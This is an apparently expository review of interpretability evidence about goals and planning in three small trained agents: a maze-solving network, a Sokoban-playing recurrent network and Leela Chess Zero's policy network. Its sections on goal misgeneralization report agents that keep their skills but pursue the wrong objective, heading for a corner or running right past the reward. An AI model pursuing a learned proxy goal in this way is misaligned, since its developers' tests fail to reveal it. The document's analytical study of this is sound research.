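# Weights, interventions and behavior as evidence about goals and planning in small trained agents

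## The three agents and the kinds of evidence about them

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on some task. Nobody writes down the finished calculation in advance or can tell from a high score how it works. In the field of interpretability, researchers try to find out by examining the inside of the network.

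Part of the field studies agents, which are networks whose outputs are actions in an environment, such as moves in a game. People readily describe a capable agent as wanting or planning something. Whether that description matches anything inside the network matters for safety, because two agents can act alike in every test their developers run and then behave differently in a new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported what they call the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

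Researchers often cite three small game-playing networks as cases where someone looked inside an agent and found a goal or a plan. One steers a mouse through a maze with cheese in it, one plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and one picks moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The claims about them rest on quite different kinds of evidence, which are easy to mix up. For each claim, it helps to ask how much of it would still be supported if nobody had watched the agent act.

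### Weights, activations, channels and kernels

Weights are fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes while processing an input, so the same weights produce different activations for different mazes.

In a convolutional network, a design suited to images and game boards, the activations are arranged in grids called channels. Each channel holds one value per location on the board. A kernel is a small block of weights, often three by three, that computes one channel from another. At each location, a three-by-three kernel multiplies the nine values in and around that location by its nine weights and adds the products.

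Suppose a kernel consists of eight zeros and a single 1, in the middle of its left-hand column, and suppose it computes channel B from channel A:

```
kernel      channel A      channel B
0 0 0       0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
1 0 0       0 5 0 0        0 0 5 0
0 0 0       0 0 0 2        0 0 0 0
            0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
```

Take the square in the second row and third column of channel B. Eight of the nine products are zero because the weight is zero, and the ninth is 1 × 5, from the square to the left. Every square takes over the value of its left-hand neighbor in this way, so the kernel copies the whole pattern one square to the right. The 2 drops off the edge of the grid, and locations beyond the edge count as zero. In symbols, with K for the kernel and r and c for row and column,

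B(r, c) = Σ K(i, j) · A(r + i, c + j), where i and j each run over −1, 0 and 1.

Here K(0, −1) = 1 and every other weight is 0, so B(r, c) = A(r, c − 1). Applying the kernel again, to B, moves the 5 one square further. Repeated applications of the same nine weights can therefore carry a value across a board of any size.

The toy is close to a real case. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes kernels in the Sokoban network that extend a planned path one square at a time. In the real network, though, a channel usually receives contributions from many other channels, each through its own kernel. The network adds these up and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A single kernel therefore determines what one channel contributes to another, but the final value also depends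 on the other contributions.

### The maze agent

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent on a modified game from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. In the original game, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. The researchers confined it to a region in the upper right corner during training to see where the agent would go when the cheese was elsewhere. They trained a series of networks, varying the size of this region.

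*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies these networks, mainly the one trained with the cheese always on a free square within the top-right 5×5 region. This network has 3.5 million parameters (weights) and 15 convolutional layers. It takes a 64×64-pixel color image of the maze and outputs probabilities for five actions: moving in each of the four directions and doing nothing. It has no memory, so the same image always yields the same probabilities. The mazes fit on a 25×25 grid and contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares.

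The agent was trained with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm (here Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO) adjusts the weights to favor actions that led to more reward. Reaching the cheese earned +10 and ended the episode. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated mazes, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward lost 0.1% of its value for each step of delay. The reward did not depend on the corner itself, but because the cheese was always near the corner, an agent that headed for the corner would have collected much the same reward as one that headed for the cheese.

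Most research on this network's internals examines a layer about halfway through, whose activations form 128 channels of 16 by 16 values. Mini and colleagues claim that the network pursues several goals depending on the maze, and that eleven of these channels track the cheese's location.

### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right on a walled grid and pushes boxes by walking into them. The goal is to get every box onto a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A single careless move can therefore make a level unsolvable, which is why researchers use the game to test planning.

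The network's design comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), by Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind. They wanted to know whether a network could learn to plan with no built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules. Their design, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), uses ConvLSTM layers, which are convolutional layers with a memory. The channels persist from one moment to the next, and extra sets of kernels, called gates, control how much old content the layer keeps and how much new content it adds. In the version DRC(3,3), three layers run three times in each time step before the agent moves, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence. Each layer has 32 channels and uses 3×3 kernels. A small ordinary network at the end turns the last layer's channels into move probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

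Later work studies a replication of the original network. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the replication at the research organization FAR.AI, followed the original set-up closely, and released the weights. The network has 1,285,125 parameters. It was trained on 900,000 levels, each a 10×10 grid with four boxes and a wall around the edge. It receives each level as an image with one colored pixel per square.

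The rewards were −0.1 for every step, +1 for a box placed on a target, −1 for a box taken off one, and +10 for solving the level. The median training level takes 30 steps to solve, so an agent that solves it in that time without taking a box off a target gets a total reward of 11 (4 for placing four boxes, plus 10 for solving the level, minus 3 for the steps). The discount factor was 0.97, so a reward 30 steps away counts about 40 percent as much as an immediate one. After about two billion steps of training, the network solved 99.3 percent of a test set of ordinary levels and 76.6 percent of a harder set.

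Based on this one network, with checks on four others, Taufeeque and colleagues claimed in 2025 that the agent stores its intended moves in particular channels and builds them up outward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They also claimed that this establishes that mesa-optimizers exist. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for actions that score well on an internal objective.

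### The chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine. In normal play it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that tries out lines of play and uses the network to judge them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the policy network alone, which takes one position and returns a probability for each legal move in a single pass. Any remaining look-ahead has to happen inside that pass. The network is strong even without search. A bot using just a slightly smaller Leela policy network, with no search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

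Leela is by far the largest of the three agents, with 109 million parameters in 15 layers. It is a transformer, the architecture behind language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, usually fragments of words, and keeps a list of activations for each token. In Leela, the 64 squares of the board take the place of the tokens, with 768 activations per square in the main stream. Components called attention heads, 24 in each layer, move information between squares. Leela has no channels or kernels like those described above, but it has a similar practical advantage because each activation belongs to a particular square. The score of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

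Unlike the other two agents, this version learned by imitating games and analyses that an earlier model had produced with tree search, rather than from rewards for its own play. Because those examples already reflected the results of looking ahead, learning to look ahead could help the network match them. This is no evidence that the network did learn it, since good enough rules of thumb might reproduce many of the same moves.

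The released model also takes the last eight positions of the game as input. Some experiments alter a position slightly, and a matching history would be hard to fabricate, so Jenner and colleagues trained the model a little further until it no longer needed the history. In their tests, the adjusted copy played as well as the original. They claim only that in certain positions Leela represents the best future moves internally and that its choice of the current move depends heavily on those representations. They did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which is what they would call search.

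### Five kinds of evidence

We can build a complete but very simple agent from the copying kernel. Channel A holds a high value wherever there is a box, the kernel computes channel B, and the agent walks to the square where B is highest. There are five ways to learn something about this agent.

Behavioral evidence comes from the inputs and outputs of the unmodified agent. An observer who tried many boards would see that this agent always walks to the square to the right of the box. Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist approach" to planning. They set aside the agent's inner workings and asked whether it coped with new layouts, learned from little data, and did better with extra time before its first move.

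The formal definition of goal misgeneralization in Langosco and colleagues is also behavioral, so one could apply it without inspecting an agent's weights or activations. An agent meets the definition if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories τ satisfy, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the trajectory if it came from something that pursues a reward, averaged over possible rewards. The other term, p_dev(τ), is its probability if it came from a "device", a fixed rule for turning observations into actions, averaged over possible rules. A reward that the agent appears to optimize is called its behavioral objective.

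Activation reading means inspecting activations on chosen inputs, by eye, with statistics, or with a probe, which is a small model trained to predict some fact from the activations. The agent runs as usual, with nothing inside it changed. For example, someone inspecting channel B would see a bright square to the right of the box on every board. Probe results can still depend on the agent's behavior, because a probe needs correct answers to train on, and these can come from what the agent does. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict where the Sokoban agent would go, using the moves it later made as the correct answers.

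In an activation intervention, the researcher changes activations while the network runs and measures the change in its output. For example, if the researcher writes a 9 into a far corner of channel B, the toy agent walks to that corner. The researcher can choose the new value by hand, set it to zero (ablation), or take it from another run (patching or resampling). In the chess experiments, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a position, replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from a slightly altered position, and let the network finish its calculation. If the preferred move changes, the replaced activations carried information that differed between the two positions and that the output depended on.

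Weight reading draws conclusions from the weights without running the network. The toy kernel's nine weights are enough to establish that, for every possible board, B is a copy of A shifted one square to the right. This generality is the method's great advantage. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast it with explanations based on measured causal effects, which hold only for the inputs that were measured. The advantage is somewhat smaller in a real network, where the conclusion that holds for all inputs covers only one kernel's contribution to a sum.

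In a weight intervention, a researcher changes weights and then runs the network to see what differs. For example, moving the 1 from the left column of the kernel to the right column makes the toy agent walk to the left of the box. Unlike an edited activation, an edited weight acts on every input from then on.

Interventions don't replace behavioral evidence, because researchers still score them by what the agent then does. Mini and colleagues count how often an edit changes the most probable action at a fork between the cheese and the corner. In Sokoban, the score is the share of levels the agent still solves, or how often it makes the move the edit was meant to produce. In chess, it is the drop in the log odds of the best move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to that move. A drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50 percent to about 18 percent. By changing the agent's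 internals and observing its behavior, a researcher can learn which internal part made the difference, which watching the intact agent can't show.

Only activation reading and weight reading can produce a result without anyone looking at the agent's actions. Activation reading can do this only when the facts being matched to the activations, such as the position of the cheese, come from the input and not from the agent's later moves.

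### Discovery, labeling and confirmation

Researchers can use evidence in three ways when making a claim such as "this channel tracks the cheese". They have to find the channel (discovery), say what it represents (labeling), and test that interpretation on a case where it could fail (confirmation).

In the toy agent, the five kinds of evidence are not equally useful for these jobs. Reading the weights is enough to discover the copying immediately, but not to label anything, because the nine numbers would be the same whether the 5 in channel A marked a box, a piece of cheese or a speck of dirt. To label channel A, we can run the network on boards whose contents we know and see what activates it. We could instead trace the weights back to the input image, where we know what each color means, but that is hard in a network with many nonlinear layers. We could then seek confirmation by changing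 channel B or the kernel and observing where the agent goes.

Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels, and saw what they track, by reading activations. They looked through the 128 channels and picked out eleven by eye. Activation pictures for one maze with the cheese in different places show a bright spot that follows the cheese. They then confirmed the finding by intervention, changing the activations and recording the agent's choices.

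The work on Leela went in a different order, with one of the discoveries starting from an intervention. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time and found one whose replacement did unusual damage. They then inferred its function from the squares it connected.

The order in which the evidence was used matters most for the Sokoban network. Its three layers compute four gates each, and each gate draws on three sets of 32 channels (the encoded image, the output of the preceding layer and the layer's own previous output) to produce 32 new ones. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 32 × 32 = 36,864 3×3 kernels, leaving aside a few further inputs. Few people could find a planning mechanism among that many kernels unaided. Taufeeque and colleagues first labeled the channels by comparing their activations with the moves that the agent went on to make. They then used the labels to choose which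 kernels to examine and to work out what a shift of one square meant in them. The shift is visible in the weights alone, but they needed the agent's later moves to interpret it as part of a plan.

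## What behavior alone showed

The claim that the maze agent learned the wrong goal came entirely from watching where it went. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the exact top right corner, then tested it in mazes with the cheese at a random spot. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, so this was goal misgeneralization and not a loss of skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with the basic idea of a navigation task in which a location can stand in for the real goal.

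Langosco and colleagues also tested their series of agents with increasingly large cheese regions. Agents with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because an agent that heads for the exact corner no longer reliably finds the cheese once its position varies within a region.

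"Go to the corner" is a hypothesis about the agent, and other objectives might fit the same routes. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged this but said that one plausible wrong objective was enough for their purposes. They tested competing objectives only for an agent from another game, CoinRun, in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The agent might have learned to move right or to move to the wall, so they built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. It reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time, which fits an objective of moving right but not one of moving to the wall.

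In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and also got an agent that typically ignored the coin. When they instead trained an agent with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level, it went for the coin wherever they put it.

Langosco and colleagues applied the formal definition of goal misgeneralization only in a simple grid world, where they computed "agent" and "device" probabilities for routes they had scripted. For a walker that always took the shortest path to the old goal square, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis (lower means more probable). For a walker that wandered at random until it hit a memorized path, it was 72 under the agent hypothesis and 69 under the device hypothesis. The definition therefore classified both walkers correctly, but Langosco and colleagues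 did not apply it to the trained maze agents, and they warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### When the maze agent goes for the cheese

The network trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region behaves less consistently. In some mazes it goes to the cheese, and in others it goes to the corner. Mini and colleagues wanted to know whether they could predict which from features of the maze.

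They drew 10,000 random seeds, which the game uses to generate its mazes, and recorded one run in each maze. In a maze without loops, the route to the cheese and the route to the corner usually start out together and then split at a single square, which they call the decision square. They discarded mazes without such a square, since the agent has no choice to make in them. They also discarded mazes with the cheese inside the 5×5 region, because they wanted to study the agent outside its training conditions. This left 5,239 runs.

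The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the mazes, so always predicting that it would reach the cheese would be right that often. A set of maze features is useful only if it predicts the outcome more accurately than this.

Mini and colleagues tried eleven features one at a time. Ten were distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the corner, measured either in steps along the maze or in a straight line. The eleventh was the distance of the cheese from the bottom left of the grid. Six features beat the baseline, with accuracies from 73.2 to 77.5 percent, and all six measured the cheese's distance from something. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help by itself with either measure.

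Their main analysis combined three distances in a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent reaches the cheese, x₁ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, x₂ is the straight-line distance between the same two squares, and x₃ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square. A negative coefficient b means that the predicted probability falls as that distance grows. The fitting procedure penalizes large coefficients, which pushes unhelpful ones to zero. Fitting the equation on 80 percent of the runs and testing it on the other 20 percent gave an average accuracy of 82.4 percent over ten random splits, which is somewhat more than a third fewer errors than the baseline made.

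From this, Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. Their argument uses only maze layouts and the outcomes of runs. They used the cheese-tracking channels only afterwards, to locate one of the goals inside the network.

The regression shows that the agent's destination depends on the maze in a regular way, but it does not show that the agent has more than one goal. An agent with a single fixed preference could produce the same pattern if it traded closeness to the corner against closeness to the cheese. The regression also only separates runs that reached the cheese from runs that did not. Mini and colleagues note that in certain mazes the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, so a run that missed the cheese did not necessarily reach the corner.

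### Which distances matter

It is harder to tell which of the distances the agent responds to, because they tend to rise and fall together, a problem called multicollinearity. Suppose two distances x and y are nearly equal in every maze. Then −x and −3x + 2y give nearly the same predictions, although y has no effect in the first formula and a positive effect in the second. We couldn't tell from the regression's accuracy which formula was closer to the truth.

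The variance inflation factor is a standard measure of the problem. It equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of one feature's variation that the other features can predict. Mini and colleagues treated values above 4 as a warning, and all six useful distances exceeded that threshold, with the lowest at 5.16. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square had a value of about 108, so the other five distances predict around 99 percent of its variation.

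To address this, they looked for coefficients whose signs stayed the same. They fitted all six distances together on 2,000 random splits of the data and reported that only the three distances in the main analysis had coefficients that never changed sign. This is a weak test, because the same distances are correlated in every split. Their second check suited the problem better. They fitted 200 regressions on random subsets of the six distances, which varied the other distances each one was fitted with, and again reported no sign changes among the three. They also reported that their conclusions held on a fresh set of 10,000 mazes.

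The coefficients they printed don't quite agree with this. The last column below comes from a smaller analysis in which they fitted the three distances on about 550 mazes for each of 13 networks trained with different cheese regions.

| Distance | Coefficient with all six distances | Coefficient with these three only | Networks with a negative coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, decision square to cheese | −1.200 | −0.577 | 13 of 13 |
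| Straight line, cheese to top-right square | −2.522 | −1.405 | 13 of 13 |
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | +0.523 | −0.516 | 9 of 13 |

The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is positive in one fit and negative in the other, the kind of sign change the test was supposed to exclude. Among the 13 networks, this coefficient is zero in three and positive in one.

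In their appendix, Mini and colleagues are strongly confident that the number of steps to the cheese influences the agent, but more cautious about the straight-line distance. They illustrate the effect of steps with two mazes that have the same straight-line distances but a longer walk to the cheese in one. The agent was far less likely to go for the cheese in that maze. The discount factor is another reason to expect steps to matter. An agent that chose optimally would have no use for the straight-line distance once it knew the number of steps.

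Still, they suspected that both distances matter, because removing either one from the three-distance regression lowered accuracy by a similar amount, to 81.9 percent without steps and 81.7 percent without the straight line. Without the distance from cheese to corner, accuracy fell to 75.9 percent. In the main text they go further and describe the agent's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual proximity. An image-processing network might well react to cheese that is close in the picture but many steps away. But given the unstable sign, the regression is weak evidence for that description.

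### Extra time in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues tested how their Sokoban networks performed on unfamiliar levels, with little training data and with extra time. Their DRC(3,3) network was trained on four-box levels, and its solve rate dropped by only 3.5 percent on seven-box levels, compared with 18.5 percent for a smaller version, DRC(1,1). With only 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the ones it had trained on, while the smaller version did 33.5 points worse. Both results are evidence against memorized solutions, but a good set of general rules for pushing boxes could also produce them.

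The test with extra time is more specific to planning, because it measures what the network gains from time alone. Guez and colleagues forced the agent to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The image stays the same during those steps, but the network's memory does not. If s is the content of the memory, x the image and g the computation the network performs in each time step, then

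s(t) = g(s(t − 1), x), with x unchanged from step to step.

The network therefore keeps processing its own earlier results without new information. The researchers ran five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and the idle steps improved performance by about 5 percent. A simpler memory network without the grid structure did not improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results when they replicated the work in 2024. Six idle steps let the network solve an extra 4.7 percent of levels, and sixteen steps helped slightly less. The extra steps helped more on levels with long solutions, but they did not help more on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine many positions. So what makes a level hard for the network is not the same as what makes it hard for A*.

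In the levels the agent solved only with the six idle steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early on average when it didn't have them. In one level it began by pushing a box one square to the right, and after a detour it could no longer get another box to its target. Given extra time, it started with a different box and solved the level. In another level, though, the extra time led the agent to place the boxes in a different order, which made it walk farther.

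The agent sometimes seems to give itself extra time. It walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on 50,000 medium-difficulty levels, after merging cycles that overlapped. Most began within the first five steps, when a wrong push can still make the level unsolvable. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles.

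They then tested whether the walking itself accomplished anything by making the agent stand still for N steps just before it would have begun a cycle of N steps. Standing still was a fairly good substitute for walking in a circle. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then followed, for at least 30 steps, the same route it had taken after the cycle. No further cycle occurred in the next N steps in 98.8 percent of runs after a natural cycle and in 82.4 percent after standing still.

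Taufeeque and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent had learned to gain time for computation by pacing. The substitution fits that account, but it would also work if pacing were a by-product, with the agent moving aimlessly until its memory settled on a course of action. They considered a version of this objection, that training had not gone on long enough to remove a useless habit, and replied that a second network, which had no memory, played worse but almost never walked in circles. The comparison is not quite fair, because a network without memory that returns to the same position will repeat the same move and stay in the cycle. A cycle can therefore make it fail the level, while the network with memory loses a few tenths of a point.

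### Planning or a slow rule of thumb

Taufeeque and colleagues use "plan" to mean a sequence of actions the agent intends to take, and "search" to mean considering many plans and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome. They thought the behavior was highly suggestive of search, but wrote that they "cannot rule out multi-step heuristics", meaning rules of thumb that take the network several rounds of computation to apply.

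Such a rule could benefit from extra time without comparing any plans. A 3×3 kernel moves information only one square per application. If the agent's rule were to start with the box that has the clearest route to a target, information about a wall on the far side of the board might take several applications to reach a square near the box. Extra steps would help by giving that information time to arrive.

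Taufeeque and colleagues replied that the network has a shortcut that feeds each channel's average and maximum over the whole board back to every square. They also noted that the network without memory takes in far more of the board in a single pass, yet plays worse. They called this weak evidence against heuristics that depend on distance, which seems right. An average over the board can indicate that there is a wall somewhere but not where it is, so the details of a route would still have to travel square by square.

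The history of training also points to a mixture. The benefit from extra time appeared within the first 70 million of the two billion training steps. After that, it kept growing on the hardest levels but shrank on the medium ones. The researchers suggest this may be because the network had learned better heuristics for the medium levels. A gain in solve rate measures how much work the network would have left unfinished if it had moved without the extra time, but not what kind of work it was.

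### Playing strength in chess

For Leela, the most obvious behavioral evidence is its strength without a search program. The bot rated above 2600 earned that rating in blitz and rapid games, which leave human opponents little time to calculate. Jenner and colleagues place its play clearly below that of the best humans and far above that of most amateurs. The network they studied is probably somewhat stronger than the bot's. On tactical puzzles, it does about as well as a chess network that DeepMind researchers trained to play without search.

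A network could perhaps play this well without looking ahead, by storing millions of finely tuned responses to patterns on the board. People can't do that, so chess players will find the idea hard to believe. Jenner and colleagues regard both look-ahead and stored heuristics as plausible explanations at the outset. They cite research suggesting that networks of this general type tend to add up the results of many shallow calculations, which would suit a large collection of heuristics. A rating is also an average over whole games, and most positions in those games may not require any calculation.

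Leela's network has a policy output, which ranks moves, and a second output that estimates who is winning. It plays better when a program tries every legal move and picks the one with the best estimate than when it plays the policy output's top-ranked move. So the policy output does not fully replace looking even one move ahead, but this result doesn't show whether the network looks ahead internally.

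Solving harder positions is somewhat stronger evidence of planning. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a much weaker network does not. Leela had to give each of the solver's correct moves a probability of at least 50 percent, and the weaker network at most 10 percent. This removes puzzles that simple pattern matching can solve. However, the weaker network has 390,000 parameters, and Leela has about 280 times as many, so Leela may be solving the remaining puzzles with a much larger set of heuristics rather than by planning.

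Mistakes are no more conclusive than successes as evidence about whether a network looks ahead. A network that misses a winning line may have failed to look ahead, or it may have looked ahead and still chosen another move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead.

### Two explanations for one move

In one of the puzzles, White has a single winning move, knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela finds the knight move.

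The network may be using look-ahead, representing the rook's arrival on h4 and scoring the knight move highly because of the checkmate that follows. Or it may not represent the rook move. In many of Leela's training examples, a certain arrangement of knight, rook, pawns and enemy king may have occurred with a knight sacrifice, and training could have turned that arrangement into a direct cue for the knight move.

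Changing the position can reveal that a network relies on a crude cue. If a Black bishop guarded h4, the bishop could capture the rook and the sacrifice would fail, but a network that relied on the arrangement of the other pieces would still play it. If the cue also included the condition that h4 is unguarded, the network would choose correctly in both positions, as it would by looking ahead. More tests might require more conditions, and with enough of them look-ahead starts to seem the simpler explanation. That is a reason to prefer look-ahead, but it doesn't rule out the cue, because a network of Leela's size has room for a great many conditions.

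The CoinRun agent's behavior at a wall it could pass through distinguished between two possible objectives, because each implied a different action there. In chess, look-ahead and a sufficiently detailed set of cues imply the same move in every position anyone has tried. The two explanations differ over whether the network represents a rook on h4 when it chooses the knight move, and no record of its moves can settle that.

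## What was read from activations

In all three agents, each relevant activation corresponds to a place on the board, so researchers can compare it with what is at that place or what happens there later.

### The channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues picked out the eleven cheese channels by eye from the 128 at a layer about halfway through the maze network. In channel 55, their main example, a patch of positive values appears where the cheese is and moves with it. Each activation covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction, so a channel gives the cheese's position only roughly.

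Mini and colleagues chose these channels without consulting the weights. The finding also doesn't depend on observing the agent's behavior, because the position of the cheese is part of the input. Behavior did suggest what to look for, since they expected to find channels like these in an agent that often went to the cheese. But anyone who knew the game would probably have checked for the cheese early on.

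The channels were chosen by eye, so there is no threshold for a second person to apply. A channel that marks the cheese faintly, or marks something else as well, might or might not be counted. The count of eleven is therefore uncertain, but the finding that several channels carry the same information, which Mini and colleagues call redundancy, doesn't depend on the exact number.

They also call the channels a representation of a goal, which goes beyond what the pictures show. An agent that avoided cheese would also have to locate it, and its channels might look the same. To tell these agents apart, we would have to observe their behavior, either normally or after changing the channels.

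The method also can't find a representation of the agent's other apparent goal, the top right corner. Researchers can put the cheese anywhere in a maze, but they can't move the corner to see which channels follow it. Finding no corner channels this way is therefore not evidence that the network lacks them.

### Probes for planned moves

A planned push in Sokoban is harder to probe for than cheese in a maze, because the plan doesn't appear in the input. The training labels for the Sokoban probes therefore came from the agent's later actions.

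In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million steps and defined two facts about each square of the board. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right, and never, which means the event doesn't happen later in the level.

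Their simplest probe looks at a single square. It takes the 32 values that one layer of the network holds in memory there and computes a score for each possible answer k:

l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 values and w_k is the list of 32 weights the probe learns for that answer. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights and uses the same ones for every square, which limits how much it can memorize about particular levels. Bush and colleagues also trained probes with 1,440 weights that also use the eight surrounding squares. They trained both kinds of probe on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more from a separate set of levels.

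On most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving it. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers used a score called macro F1. For a single answer, let P be the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct, and R the share of the true cases that it finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro F1 is the average over the five answers, so a rare direction counts as much as "never".

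For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board. The probes trained on the network's memory did far better. Including the surrounding squares barely improved them but helped the raw-board probes considerably. So the network computes information about each square's future that a simple probe can't get from the raw board at that square and its neighbors, and it stores this information at that square.

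In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues applied the same square-by-square method to the FAR.AI network. Each layer of that network has two sets of 32 memory channels, or 64 values per square, and they usually combined all three layers. They trained the probes on hard levels and tested them on 1,000 medium levels. They left the first five steps of each episode out of the training data because the plan was still forming.

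| What the probe predicted | Best F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Which way a box will next move from this square | 86.4 |
| Which way the agent will next move from this square | 72.3 |
| Whether the agent will move the box on this square next | 74.2 |
| Whether the target on this square will receive the next box | 54.3 |
| Whether the agent is currently walking in a circle | 31.0 |

The last probe took the whole board as its input and scored 31.0 percent. A probe that always answered "yes" would score 12.8 percent, which implies that the agent was walking in a cycle about 7 percent of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues considered the probe not much better than that baseline and concluded that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle. But this kind of probe can find only what it can compute as a weighted sum of activations, and the network might hold the information in another form. The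 failure is also only weak evidence against the idea that the agent paces to gain time, since it could do that without keeping any record of it.

A probe's success can also be misleading. Another probe predicted the network's own estimate of its future reward from activations across the whole board, and accounted for at least 97.7 percent of the variation in that estimate. This result may not reflect stored judgments about how good the position is, because a probe given only each channel's average over the board did nearly as well. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that both probes indirectly count the squares the agent still has to step on. The agent loses points with every step, so that count nearly determines the future reward.

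### Watching the plan form

When Bush and colleagues drew their probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. Over the first steps of a level, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, a longer route replaced one that had a problem, or a box's route switched to a different target. The researchers thought this resembled a search from both ends that also evaluates what it finds. They based this on selected examples and described the analysis as qualitative.

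They also measured the growth by making the agent stand still for five steps, which gives the network 15 extra rounds of computation, and scoring the probes after each round. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the scores rose over the rounds. Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same in 2024. During idle steps, their box probe predicted a direction for more and more squares, the chains of arrows leading from the boxes got longer, and the predictions became more accurate. Part of this increase in accuracy may come from the probe, because it wasn't trained on the opening steps and may read them poorly.

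The solve rates did not show what the network does with extra time. These results show that it uses at least some of that time to bring its stored values closer to the moves it will eventually make. We would expect this if the network were completing a plan, but a slow rule of thumb could produce the same improvement.

To distinguish search from such a rule, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for two plans for the same box represented at once, or for a value attached to each plan that could be used to choose between them. They found neither. In one level, the probe's arrows first sent a box down and to the right and later sent it another way, but these plans appeared one after the other. They concluded that the probes provided very little evidence of search, although together with interventions they provided strong evidence of a plan.

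Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes on each copy and counted how many more levels it solved when given five idle steps. Copies with better probe scores also gained more from the idle steps, which Bush and colleagues took as a sign that the agent uses the represented moves for planning. But many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself.

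### From probes to single channels

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of the Sokoban network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once (here eight), in the hope that each feature will have a clear meaning. Some features matched the agent's next move. The researchers then noticed that individual channels of the original network matched it too, which gave them a simpler way to read the network.

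| Next move | F1 of one channel (%) | F1 of a probe (%) | F1 of an autoencoder feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 91.7 | 91.7 | 84.1 |
| Down | 88.8 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Left | 85.1 | 85.0 | 76.2 |
| Right | 91.7 | 92.2 | 85.8 |

A single channel did about as well as a trained probe and better than the autoencoder. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues extended this to the whole network and inspected all 96 channels by hand.

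| Group | What the channels mark | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Movement in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, at one square | The agent's next move, marked where the agent stands | 4 |
| Next action, everywhere | The agent's next move, marked on every square | 4 |
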